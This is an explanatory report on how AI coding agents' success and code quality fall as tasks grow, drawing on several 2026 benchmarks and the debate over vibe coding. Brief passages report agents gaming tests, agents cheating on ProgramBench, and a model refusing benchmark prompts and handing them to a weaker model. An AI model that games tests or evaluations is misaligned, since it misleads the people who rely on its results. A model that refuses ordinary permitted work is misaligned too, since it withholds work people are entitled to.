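# How AI-written code gets worse as the task grows, and what that means for vibe coding and reviewed use

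## What do "code quality", "task size" and "vibe coding" mean?

A computer program is made of written instructions called source code, and until recently people typed nearly all of it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write code from a request in ordinary English. The software writer Martin Fowler (2026) observed in *Vibe Coding* that many programmers have let LLMs write all of their code since November 2025.

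Even if AI-written code gets worse as a program grows, it doesn't follow that having a person read the code helps more in a large program than in a small one, because a large program is also harder to read. A common view combines the two claims: the code is reliable at fifty lines and unreliable at fifty thousand, so human review matters more as the program grows. Rick Brewster, who wrote the image editor Paint.NET, had Anthropic's Claude write 180,000 lines for it. In a note that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in September 2026, Brewster said he "cannot possibly review" them.

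### What happens in a session with a coding agent

An LLM on its own only continues text. Given "the cat sat on the", it will almost certainly supply "mat", an example from Willison's *How coding agents work*. A coding agent is an LLM inside another program, the harness, which gives the model tools to open and change files, search the project or run commands. The model writes a request to use a tool in a fixed format. The harness finds that request in the text, carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which then writes its next request. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* describes this as "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two popular coding agents.

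Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and reads the files involved, edits them and runs the tests again. If some still fail, it repeats the process. The user can interrupt at any point, or leave and come back to a finished change.

A test is a small program that runs part of a larger one and checks the result, for example that an order of two £5 items comes to £10. Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work, and they usually notice one by running old tests. Willison warned in *Vibe engineering* (2025) that without tests, a new change can break an unrelated feature and nobody will know.

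Researchers who compare agents also keep hidden tests, which the agent never sees, because an agent that can see the tests can write code that passes them and does little else. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents build a program and then keep extending it, also hides its tests because a test suite gives hints about how its author expected the program to be organised.

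Teams normally submit finished work as a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the project's shared code. It shows the lines added and removed (the "diff"), and colleagues read it, comment, and accept or refuse it. Most human code review happens at this point.

Task size also matters because a model can take in only so much text at once, a limit called its context window. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the harness resends the conversation each time. The window has to hold the user's instructions, the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands. When it is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. A new session starts with no conversation, only whatever standing notes the user or the tool has saved. A fifty-line program fits easily in the window, but with a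 very large program the agent works from whichever parts its searches have found.

### Correctness and maintainability

Code quality has two halves. Correctness is whether the program does what someone asked of it. Maintainability is how easily a person, or another agent, can understand the code and change it later. The two come apart easily, and a few lines of Python are enough to show it:

```python
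def invoice_total(price):
    return round(price * 1.20, 2)

def refund_amount(price):
    return round(price * 1.20, 2)
```

Both functions add 20% sales tax to a price. They pass a test that inputs 100 and expects 120, and the shop's customers see nothing wrong. Then the tax rate rises to 25%. Whoever makes the change has to know that the rate appears in two places. If they update only the invoice function, customers who pay 125 get 120 back, and the old refund test still passes because it expects 120. A tidier version would keep the rate in one place and have both functions look it up, but it would pass the same tests when first written.

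Two copies of the same code are a nuisance. The blog post *Some thoughts on LLM coding* describes a private web application that grew by small requests to a model until it had half a dozen functions that did nearly the same thing: fetch some records, add something to them and display them. Another developer, whom Willison quoted in *After months of coding with LLMs* in May 2025, found the same method declared again in several files, and "no overarching plan". Programmers use the term technical debt for the slower or riskier work that such shortcuts cause later. Each account is one person's experience, and the second concerns models that are now well over a year old. But they are typical of what people mean when they say that AI-written code is fine in pieces and poor as a whole.

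Correctness is the easier part of code quality to measure, because researchers can run tests and count how many pass. But the tests can also be wrong. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 242 tasks from real sessions between developers and agents. Some of their tests rejected valid solutions that were built in an unexpected way, and others passed incomplete ones. The team tried the tests on deliberately broken programs and on new attempts by an agent that had not seen the tests, then rewrote the bad tests. This raised the tests' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to passing good solutions and failing bad ones, by 7 to 9 percentage points. In most studies, then, "correct" means that the code passed the tests somebody wrote, so a program with a security hole that no test covers can still count as correct.

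Maintainability can't be checked by running tests, so researchers measure it indirectly. Lu and colleagues have an LLM grade each change three times, giving 0 to 2 points each for clarity, design and fit with the surrounding project, where 0 means a flaw serious enough to block a merge. A change passes if its median total is at least 3 out of 6 and no single quality scores 0 more than once. They added this check because a project's maintainers might reject a change that passes every test. Orlanski and colleagues compute their figures from the code itself, such as the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Neither method directly measures how much work the next change will take, which is what a project's owner cares about.

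### Four meanings of task size

Lines of code are the obvious measure of task size, but they can be counted for the whole program or only for the change made to it. Lu and colleagues use the size of the change, and include only tasks whose original solution altered between 100 and 5,000 lines, not counting tests. The common claim about fifty and fifty thousand lines is about the size of the program. A one-line fix in a program of 700,000 lines is a tiny change, but the place to make it may be very hard to find.

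A second measure of task size is the number of hours a skilled person would need. Hours make it possible to compare different programming languages and kinds of job, but they depend on the person, since someone who knows a program will fix it faster than a newcomer. They can also make a job seem harder for an agent than it is. Apart from Claude's 180,000 lines, Paint.NET has about 700,000, which Brewster has worked on for over 20 years. At that rate, Claude's part would have taken him about five years. This is a crude estimate, because much of those 20 years must have gone on things other than adding lines, but it suggests that human hours may be a poor guide to how much an agent can do.

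Other researchers measure task size by the number of files or repositories that a change touches (a repository is a project's files together with their history). This is a proxy for coordination, because changes in different files have to be consistent with each other. In *BC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks in a specialised language for business software, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both did more than 20 percentage points worse when the right solution changed more than one file. When the same benchmark's tasks are grouped by line count, Opus 4.6 solved 78.5% of those that needed ten lines or fewer, 49.6% of those that needed 11 to 25, and 50.0% of the longer ones. The whole drop came at about ten lines, but the two larger groups held only 23 and 24 tasks, too few to show much about how the success rate changes beyond that.

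The last measure is the number of successive changes to one program. SlopCodeBench includes a task to build a tool that searches source code. At first the tool has to handle only Python files. The second request adds two more programming languages, the third and fourth add more elaborate kinds of search, and the fifth adds another three languages. Each request is modest, but an agent that assumed Python throughout its first version has to rewrite large parts of it at the second request and again at the fifth. Keeping the language-specific parts separate avoids this. The agent starts each step without the earlier conversation, so it has only its old code to work from. Counting lines or files for any single step would miss this difficulty, because it comes from decisions made several steps earlier.

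A result about one of these measures may not hold for another, and none of them is the same as difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. It found twelve tasks that none of the agents solved, although they were small in lines and files and human annotators had marked them as easy. The best agent found the right file for all twelve. One task involved a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib that doubled a figure's resolution. The agent diagnosed the bug correctly but then tried to prevent the doubling by editing four other files.

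Two later papers suggest what the simple counts miss. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the number of edits is a poor guide to how hard a task is. The amount of existing code an agent has to understand grew with task size more often than the number of edits did, and it better predicted errors on SWE-bench Verified. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) found that success can be predicted in advance by combining features of the correct change, the project around it and the wording of the request. An agent that writes a very long program from scratch in one go may therefore still do badly at a two-line repair to someone else's program, or at the eighth change to its own.

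### Vibe coding and reviewed use

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. *Word: vibecoding, vibe coding* (O'Toole, 2025), a message to a linguists' mailing list, dates the post to 2 February. Willison copied it to his weblog on the 6th and has given that as the date of the coinage. Karpathy's idea was to "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change the tool proposed without reading the diffs and pasted error messages back in without comment. When a bug would not go away, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it did. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects", but he already noticed a problem with size, that "the code grows beyond my usual comprehension".

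The phrase "vibe coding" spread within weeks. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, complained that people were already applying it to any code written with an LLM's help. He uses it to mean building software with an LLM without reviewing the code. If a person has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain to someone else how it works, he considers it ordinary software development, even if a model wrote every line. His rule for production code was to commit nothing he couldn't explain to someone else. This report calls the practice Willison was defending "reviewed use", in which a person reads, tests and understands the code and takes responsibility for it.

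In October 2025 Willison half-jokingly proposed the name "vibe engineering" for the way experienced professionals work with agents while staying accountable for the result. By February 2026 he conceded that "agentic engineering" was becoming the preferred term, and he now uses it. Fowler calls much the same thing "agentic programming". He wants to distinguish it from vibe coding and regrets that so many people use the catchier term for both.

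Academic papers also define vibe coding in different ways. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an "engineering methodology" in which the human acts as a "quality arbiter". This is far from Karpathy's weekend projects, though in both cases developers judge results without reading the code line by line. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources up to September 2026. To cover them all, it used a minimum definition in which the developer states what is wanted in natural language and an LLM writes and revises the code. That definition leaves out review. Karpathy's stricter form adds two conditions, that line-by-line review is reduced or absent and that the developer accepts or rejects the output mainly by how it behaves. Of the 239 sources that characterised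 the practice, 58 treated it as AI-assisted development and 33 as programming by end users or non-programmers, with some sources counted in more than one category.

The narrow sense is more useful for the question of task size because it depends on whether anyone read the code. A study that used the broad sense may have studied people who checked every line, so it helps to check what the participants did before relying on its findings about "vibe coding". There are also many levels of review between reading nothing, as in the narrow sense, and reading everything. Willison, who firmly distinguished vibe coding from reviewed use in 2025, was no longer reviewing every line of his production code by May 2026.

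## How does success change as a single task gets larger?

Coding agents now rarely fail at small repairs. Most of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified require changing only a few lines. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a now-archived leaderboard, showed Claude Opus 5 solving 97.0% of them on 1 September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%. These scores are probably slightly inflated, because the projects and their fixes are public and may have been in the models' training data. Writing a short function from scratch is presumably no harder, since the agent doesn't first have to find the right place in an existing project.

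An agent that solves 97% of the 500 problems leaves about 15 unsolved, too few to tell good agents apart. Researchers now test agents on single requests that take hundreds or thousands of lines of code, and their success rates are much lower.

### Changes of a few hundred lines

CropChat is a set of 242 tasks that Lu and colleagues drew from real coding sessions. Each task gives the agent an existing project and a written list of requirements. The original changes had a median size of 411 lines, added and deleted combined, in eight files. The team paired four models with three harnesses, ran each of the 12 pairs three times on every task, and stopped any run that took longer than 45 minutes. A run succeeded only if it passed every hidden test and the quality check.

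Kimi K3 in the Codex harness did best, at 39.3%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to 25% in every harness, and GLM-5.2 ranged from 21.1% to 24.3%. The quality check rejected only 2.1% of the runs that had passed the tests, so nearly all the failures came from incorrect code. The team did not test GPT-6 or any Claude model as a solver, and I expect the strongest models of late 2026 to score higher.

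Larger tasks in the set tended to be harder. All 36 runs failed on 61 of the 239 tasks with a full set of scores. The median change for those 61 was 766 lines, compared with 367.5 for the 178 tasks that at least one run solved. Agents still solved some larger tasks, since half of those 178 needed more than 367.5 lines.

Projects with large tasks might also be hard for other reasons, such as their programming language, so Lu and colleagues compared tasks within the same project. They ranked the tasks by size and by the share of runs that solved them, measured each rank against the project's average, and correlated the two. A correlation of −1 would mean that success always fell as size rose, and 0 that the two had no consistent relation. They got −0.416, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.524 to −0.316. The square of −0.416 is about 0.17, so the number of lines accounts for roughly a sixth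 of the variation in these ranks. Size matters, but most of the difference in difficulty between tasks in the same project comes from other factors.

The length of the task statement predicted failure just as well, with a correlation of −0.425. The number of files predicted it slightly less well, at −0.345. A CropChat statement is a flat list of requirements, so a longer one usually has more of them, and they take more code to meet. The extra requirements could be causing the failures, with the extra lines of code a by-product. Lu and colleagues report each correlation separately, without holding the other factor constant, so their data can't show whether this is so.

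Such an adjustment also made a large difference to another result in the same study. Agents succeeded in 36.6% of runs on tasks where the developer had never objected to the original agent's work, and 25.8% where the developer had. But developers had sent a median of one message in the first group and four in the second. Adjusting for the number of messages shrank the gap to 2.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −14 to +13.

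Vague requests are another possible explanation, but CropChat removes much of the vagueness before the agent starts. In one session, a developer asked an assistant what could be improved on a blog page, then replied "fix them all" when it listed several problems. The finished task statement turns this exchange into six explicit requirements, down to which page numbers the navigation bar should show when the reader is on the fifth of ten pages.

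In 87.6% of the tasks built from these sessions and from a company's internal ones, the developer added at least one requirement after the opening message. When a model wrote task statements from the opening message alone, the statements fully covered 49% of the requirements for work done in one session and 26% for work spread over several. Someone who asks for a large change in a single message has probably left out at least half of the requirements, so the result may suit them less well than the CropChat scores suggest.

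### Changes in several repositories

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 real features and bug fixes that each required changes to at least two repositories. One task was to add the same new behaviour to Sentry's error-reporting libraries for Go, Python and Ruby. For each task, the agent can see and edit all the relevant repositories at once, along with up to 20 others from the same family of projects. A task counts as solved only if every repository that needed a change passes all its hidden tests.

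GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex did best, at 42.5%. It got at least one repository right in 83.3% of the tasks. The three models that led on small repairs all fell a long way:

| Model | Small repairs, SWE-bench Verified (September 2026) | Changes across repositories, WideSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 26.7% |

This is better evidence than a comparison of different models on different benchmarks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. The harnesses differ, and WideSWE's tasks are recent, so the models are less likely to have seen the answers. Half of the tasks are also new features. Having to get several repositories right explains only part of the fall. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 63.6% of the individual repositories, far below its 96.2% on small repairs, so each repository's share of the work was harder too.

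All seven combinations of model and harness did worse on tasks with three repositories than on tasks with two. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded on 38.46% of tasks with three and 42.99% of tasks with two. But only 13 tasks had three repositories, so one more success would have raised its rate on them from 5 out of 13 to 6 out of 13, or 46%, which is higher than its rate on tasks with two.

The agent's success rate in each repository rose from 63.08% in the two-repository tasks to 66.67% in the three-repository ones. If success in each repository were independent, the agent would complete about 40% of the two-repository tasks and 30% of the three-repository tasks. The observed fall in task completion was smaller. Wang and colleagues suggest that coordination may become harder as repositories are added, but their results are at least as consistent with the simpler explanation that a third repository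 gives the agent a third chance to fail a test.

In 59% of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in Codex, it had changed every repository it needed to but got something wrong. In 38%, it had missed part of the job, for example by changing only Sentry's Go library when the request covered three languages. An agent's own tests may not catch the first kind of failure. In one task, the agent had to send information about a program's crash from one Sentry component to another. The request called for structured data, but the agent used a plain string on both sides and in its own tests, so the tests passed.

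Dividing a large job by repository did not increase the total number of tasks solved when Wang and colleagues tried it on 89 of the tasks. They ran the agent separately in each repository with the same prompt. The separate runs solved 32 tasks, compared with 36 for the joint runs, and made about three times as many requests to the model. They solved more of the 29 bug fixes (13, compared with 10) but fewer of the 60 features (19, compared with 26).

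Separate runs mainly helped where the joint run had skipped work. They succeeded 60% of the time on failing repositories that the joint run had left untouched, but only 9% of the time on those where it had tried and failed. Some features also depended on seeing the other repositories. In one task, two repositories had to behave identically, and the joint run compared them and corrected a difference that the separate runs left in place. Dividing a large task can prevent omissions, but it does little to correct a mistaken design.

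### Whole programs

When an agent writes a program from scratch, it also has to choose the language, the files and the overall design. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) tested this by having agents rebuild 200 existing open-source programs, including the video converter FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The smallest is a 212-line command-line tool, the largest has 2.7 million lines, and the median is 8,635 lines.

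The agent gets the program's documentation and the finished program, which it can run on any input but not read. It has no source code or internet access. It must write a new program, in any language, that does the same thing, and it has up to 1,000 steps and six hours. Hidden tests, a median of 770 per program, then compare the two programs' output. The team wrote these tests with another agent, which could see the original source code.

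None of the nine models reproduced any program completely. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 6 of the 200 programs (3%). All the models did better on small command-line utilities than on systems such as FFmpeg and the PHP language. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, since no model fully rebuilt a 212-line program in the set either.

The agent also has to work out some of what the program should do. *ProgramBench Vetted* points out that the documentation gives only part of the required behaviour, and the agent must infer the rest by running the original. Vetto, a company that sells training data, produced this revised set of 50 tasks, and it also found duplicated tests and other fairness problems. Yang, Lieret and colleagues had checked their tests for the most obvious unfairness and found none that used an option missing from the documentation. Still,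 an agent that must discover what a program does is solving a different problem from one that has a full description.

The agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, usually long before the limit, so they did not fail for lack of time. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands per program and wrote nearly all its code in a single step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands but did worse than Opus 4.7, which used 157. So the agents often stopped with large parts of the program missing or wrong, and working longer did not reliably fix this.

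The rebuilt programs were also structured differently from the originals. In the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests, the solutions had a median of 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. Four models that the team examined more closely wrote 10% to 29% as many functions as the original programmers, and their functions were 8% to 62% longer on average. Some of the difference must come from missing features, since a program can pass three quarters of the tests without doing everything the original does. A program of 1,200 lines can also fit comfortably in three files. The originals behind these runs were much smaller than the benchmark's median of 8,635 lines, so we can't infer much from these figures about how the agents would organise a large program that worked.

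The first complete solution came within a week. Kilian Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's two lead researchers, announced on 12 May that GPT-5.5 had solved one program, writing it in C at one reasoning setting and in Python at another. Later scores need careful interpretation. Claude Fable 5, the public version of a stronger Anthropic model, refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports a 100% fallback rate for Fable on ProgramBench, so a ProgramBench score listed for Fable doesn't measure Fable's own ability. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs its own coding benchmark, says the ProgramBench team has also reported agents cheating with the internet blocked.

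Agents do far better when they have a full description of the program. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave them an empty folder, a document describing the required behaviour, and a second document fixing the names and inputs of the functions that the tests would call. The 17 tasks, each based on a real open-source project, include a parser for a configuration format, a URL parser and a set of navigation filters for 3D positions. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 15 of them, passing every hidden test. Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode solved 14, and the two lowest-ranked models solved one each.

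Yang, Shi and colleagues don't report how long each program is, only how many groups of tests it has, which is a rough guide to how much it must do. Of the 18 combinations of model and harness, 17 solved the message-signing library, which had four groups, and only three solved a tool for keeping large files in the version-control system Git, which had 18 groups. But the two hardest tasks had fewer groups than the Git tool. No combination solved the navigation filters, with 11 groups, and only GPT-6 Astra solved a program that detects patterns in prose, with seven. The kind of program seems to matter at least as much as how much it must do.

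These scores may be too high because the team deliberately drew the first 11 tasks from well-known projects that the models have very likely seen in training. The team changed the names and blocked the original packages, but a model may still recognise a project and recall its code. Each combination also attempted each task only once.

### How much of the fall comes from the scoring

Every benchmark above counts a task as solved only if all its tests pass. This penalises size by itself, since an agent with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 400 independent tests would pass all of them only about two thirds of the time. Zero2Repo gives enough detail to see how much this matters. Its 18 combinations made 306 runs, of which 134 passed everything. Another 121 finished and failed at least one test, and 95 of those passed at least 90% of their tests. Counting near misses as successes changes the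 result a great deal:

| Share of hidden tests a run must pass | Zero2Repo runs that would count as solved, out of 306 |
|---|---|
| All | 134 (43.8%) |
| At least 99% | 157 (51.3%) |
| At least 95% | 214 (69.9%) |
| At least 90% | 229 (74.8%) |

One run of Claude Opus 5.5 failed the prose-pattern task with 387 of 388 tests passing. A 95% threshold would have counted that run as a success, but on ProgramBench the same threshold raised the best model's score only from zero to 3%. The low scores of May 2026 came from programs with a lot missing, while most of the failures of October 2026 came from programs that were nearly correct.

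Yang, Lieret and colleagues warn that even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. A parser that mishandles one rare escape character and a payment system that sometimes charges twice could each fail one test in 388. Yang, Shi and colleagues have not yet worked out what caused the individual failures in their runs. Strict scoring is probably right for someone who doesn't intend to read the code, because they have no other way of learning which behaviour is wrong.

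The hidden tests can be wrong too. Lu and colleagues took 30 CropChat tasks whose tests they had already revised and asked GPT-6 Astra to judge each submitted change independently. By its judgement, the revised tests rejected 34% of GPT-5.6 Terra's correct changes and 49% of GPT-5.5's, and accepted 24% and 30% of their incorrect ones. On balance the tests were too harsh, passing 48% of Terra's changes and 41% of GPT-5.5's when Astra judged 57% and 54% correct. The 30 tasks were not a random sample, so these corrections can't be applied to the other 212. But even if the tests had wrongly rejected half of Kimi K3's correct work across all CropChat tasks, its score would rise from 39% to about 79%, before subtracting the incorrect work that the tests accepted. That is still well below the scores on small repairs.

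Time limits also cause some failures. Kimi K3 ran out of time in 6.1% of its CropChat runs in Codex and in 12.7% of those in the slower Pi harness. On Zero2Repo, 28 of the 172 failures hit the two-hour limit, and another 19 ended without the agent submitting anything. Timeouts are related to task size only because larger tasks take longer, and a developer who could wait another hour would see fewer of them.

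Even after these allowances, agents do worse on larger tasks, but the decline is gradual, and none of these benchmarks has a line count at which agents suddenly stop working. The sharp drop at about ten lines in *BC-Bench* came from an unusual business language and an older model. In CropChat, with different models and more common languages, agents solved many tasks that needed several hundred lines.

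### Measuring size in human hours

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a task's size by how long a skilled person would take to do it. It has a model attempt tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its success rate against human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which that curve falls to 50%, not how long the agent runs. For example, GPT-6 Astra spent 4 hours 13 minutes on all 17 Zero2Repo tasks, or about 15 minutes each, but a person would take far longer to write most of those programs.

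The curve has a simple form. If H is the 50% horizon and t is the time a person needs, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is eight hours and k is 1. The model would then succeed on half of the eight-hour tasks and on 89% of the one-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only for tasks of two hours or less, and 99% only for tasks of about five minutes. So a horizon of a working day doesn't mean that someone can hand over a day's work and expect it back finished. It doesn't even promise that an hour's work will be right.

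A 50% success rate can also mean either that a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves every task on some attempts and fails it on others. CropChat's repeated runs show a mixture of the two. Across combinations of task, model and harness, all three runs failed in 60.9% of cases, all three succeeded in 16.2%, and the results were split in the rest. Kimi K3 in Codex solved 57.3% of the tasks at least once in three tries, but only 23.8% all three times. Running the agent again therefore often helps, if there is a way to tell which attempt was right.

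The tasks that agents can handle have grown quickly in size, but a year's change is hard to quantify because the scores above all date from 2026 and the benchmarks share few models. In August 2025, METR (2025) tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete individual pull requests well enough to pass all the tests from the human developer's version. In October 2026, Zero2Repo tested whether agents could build whole libraries, and the best agent delivered 15 of 17.

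Some of that change comes from what researchers chose to measure. The October result is also less certain than it looks, because the same GPT-6 Astra solved only 12 of the 17 tasks in the OpenCode harness. It missed four that it had solved in Codex and solved one that it had failed in Codex by two tests out of 507.

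## What happens when an agent keeps extending its own program?

All the tasks so far ended when the agent handed in its work, but most programs keep changing after that, often for years. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that maintenance accounts for 60% to 80% of software's lifetime cost. An agent that keeps extending its own program has to build on its earlier decisions, and some bad ones cause no problems until a later request arrives.

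### How SlopCodeBench works

Orlanski and colleagues built SlopCodeBench to measure this. The first version, in March 2026, had 20 problems. The revised version has 36, including a password manager, a backup scheduler and a spreadsheet grader. The results below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise. Each problem is a series of three to eight requests, called checkpoints, with 196 in all.

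At the first checkpoint, the agent starts with an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new request and the code it wrote before. The requests describe only what the program must accept and return, so the agent decides how many files and functions to write and what goes in each. The standard prompt includes an instruction to meet the specification in full and the sentence "That is all you need to do." The agent never sees the tests. It has two hours per checkpoint and no spending limit.

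SlopCodeBench makes the agent build each step on its own earlier code, including any mess it left there. Some other benchmarks give the agent a correct reference solution before each new step, which makes each step a fair test in itself but removes the mess from the step before.

In the code-search problem described earlier, the quickest first version hard-codes the file ending `.py` in the main loop and passes every test. The second checkpoint adds nine more file endings and lets each search rule apply to only some languages. The agent now has to move the file-finding code into its own function and rearrange the main program before it can add these features. The third checkpoint adds patterns such as `print($X)`, which matches a call to `print` whatever is inside the brackets. Plain text search can't do this reliably, so the tool has to parse each language.

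In one solution, a single function called `find_matches_in_file()` reached 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint. It handled every kind of rule in a chain of branches, branched on the kind of rule again inside its loop, and contained nearly all of the program's decision points. Hard-coding `.py` in the loop at the start was reasonable, since nobody had asked for other languages and writing code for requests that never come is wasteful. The code got worse because the agent added each new feature to the same function when the program needed reorganising.

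### Erosion and verbosity

A test suite can't detect this kind of decay, so Orlanski and colleagues compute two figures from the code after every checkpoint.

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its overly complex functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly its number of decision points plus one. A function with no branches or loops has a complexity of 1, and each `if` adds 1. Every function then gets a "mass":

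mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Because of the square root, a function four times as long has only twice the mass, so complexity counts for more than length. Erosion compares the functions whose complexity is above 10, a cut-off taken from the Python analysis tool Radon, with the whole program:

erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Take an invented program with three functions:

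| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 100 | 26 × 10 = 260 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| C | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

Only A is above the cut-off, so erosion is 260/301, or 0.86. A programmer could split A into five functions, each with 20 lines and a complexity of 6. The program would have as many lines and decision points as before, but no function would have a complexity above 10, so erosion would fall to 0.

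The measure can change abruptly when a function crosses the cut-off. If the programmer had split A into two 50-line halves with complexities of 13 and 14, erosion would have fallen only to 0.82, although each half would be much easier to read than A. Orlanski and colleagues also tried cut-offs of 8 and 12 and other weights for length. In every variant, erosion barely predicted whether the agent would pass the next checkpoint, so a high score describes the code but doesn't show that it slows later work.

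Verbosity is simpler:

verbosity = (lines that are duplicated or match a wasteful pattern) / (all lines)

A line that matches a pattern and is also duplicated counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 lines that match a pattern and 30 duplicated lines, with 10 in both groups, its verbosity is 70/200, or 0.35. The patterns are small, such as writing `a < b and b < c` in Python instead of `a < b < c`, or working out the smaller of two numbers by hand instead of calling `min()`.

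### How the programs decayed

Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models, and none solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). Those 29 checkpoints were spread over half of the 36 problems, an average of about 1.6 in each. So even the best agent usually had a fully working program for one or two checkpoints at most.

Each checkpoint's tests include all the earlier ones, so a mistake at the second checkpoint can make every later checkpoint fail. Without the older tests, GPT-5.5 passed 55 checkpoints (28.1%). In 26 of those, the new feature worked but the program failed an older test that the agent had either broken or never passed. Counting only the core tests, which cover behaviour that the request states or shows, GPT-5.5 passed 66.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 67.3%. The programs mostly did the main thing requested but failed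 on the rest.

In the first version of the study, which tested 11 models, the average cost of a checkpoint also rose 2.9 times between the start and end of a problem. Some of that increase would happen even with well-kept code, because a longer program takes more reading.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of 10 or more rose from 3.6 to 23.7, though a growing program would gain some of these anyway. The average complexity of the worst function is more informative, and it rose from 27.5 to 69.0.

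The clearest case is a command-line resource manager called forge, which Claude Opus 4.7 extended over eight checkpoints. Its `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity from 13 to 92. By the formula above, its mass went from about 80 to about 1,425. At first the program read the user's options with argparse, Python's standard module for this. By the end the agent had replaced argparse with hand-written code that had one branch for options written like `--role admin` and a nearly identical one for `--role=admin`. It repeated this pair for seven options without writing a shared function.

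Copying of this kind explains most of the growth in verbosity. Over a run, the share of duplicated lines grew by 96%, while the density of lines that matched a wasteful pattern grew by only 0.3%. But models go wrong in different ways. In a blog post about two models from early 2026, Orlanski wrote that Opus 4.6 copied code and sprawled, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction. Both still produced oversized functions that did nearly everything.

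### Is this worse than what people write?

Human-written code also decays, so Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 past versions of each to see how the scores changed.

| | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Human projects, latest version (average) | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agents' programs, all checkpoints (average) | 0.44 | 0.68 |
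| Human projects, rise per sampled version | 0.0022 | 0.0053 |
| Agents' programs, rise per checkpoint | 0.0144 | 0.0264 |

A rough calculation suggests that most of the erosion gap between agents' code and people's code is there as soon as the agent finishes the first checkpoint, and that later changes widen it. The average problem has 5.4 checkpoints, so a run has about 4.4 steps between them. At 0.0264 per step, erosion rises by about 0.12 over a run. If the average is 0.68, the first version must already score about 0.6, which is nearly twice the human average.

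The rates of change in agent and human code are hard to compare because an agent's step often adds a large feature to a small program, while two sampled versions of a human project may be months apart and differ by very little relative to its size. A messy 100-line function changes the score of a 2,000-line program far more than that of a 200,000-line one. The direction of change also differs less between agents and humans than the rates suggest. Among human projects with at least five sampled versions, 68% ended up more verbose than they started, compared with 75.5% for agents. The difference is larger for erosion, which rose in 53% of human projects.

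A more basic problem with the verbosity score is that Orlanski and colleagues wrote its rules to catch wasteful patterns in agents' code, so agents were bound to score worse than people, whose bad habits may be different. Duplication doesn't depend on those rules, and it caused most of the increase during runs. The finding that agents' code gets more verbose is therefore more reliable than the finding that it is 2.3 times as verbose as people's. Duplication isn't always a fault, though. Hugging Face's transformers library was the most verbose well-known project in the sample, at 0.451, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

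The scores also depend heavily on the version of the scoring rules. On his blog, Orlanski reported a verbosity of 0.932 and an erosion of 0.490 for Claude Opus 4.5. The March paper lists what appears to be the same run, with identical cost and pass rates, at 0.287 and 0.710. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark and hosts its leaderboard, once listed Opus 4.7's verbosity as 0.357 and now lists the same run as 0.481. It is reasonable to compare programs scored under the same version, but a verbosity of 0.4 doesn't mean much by itself.

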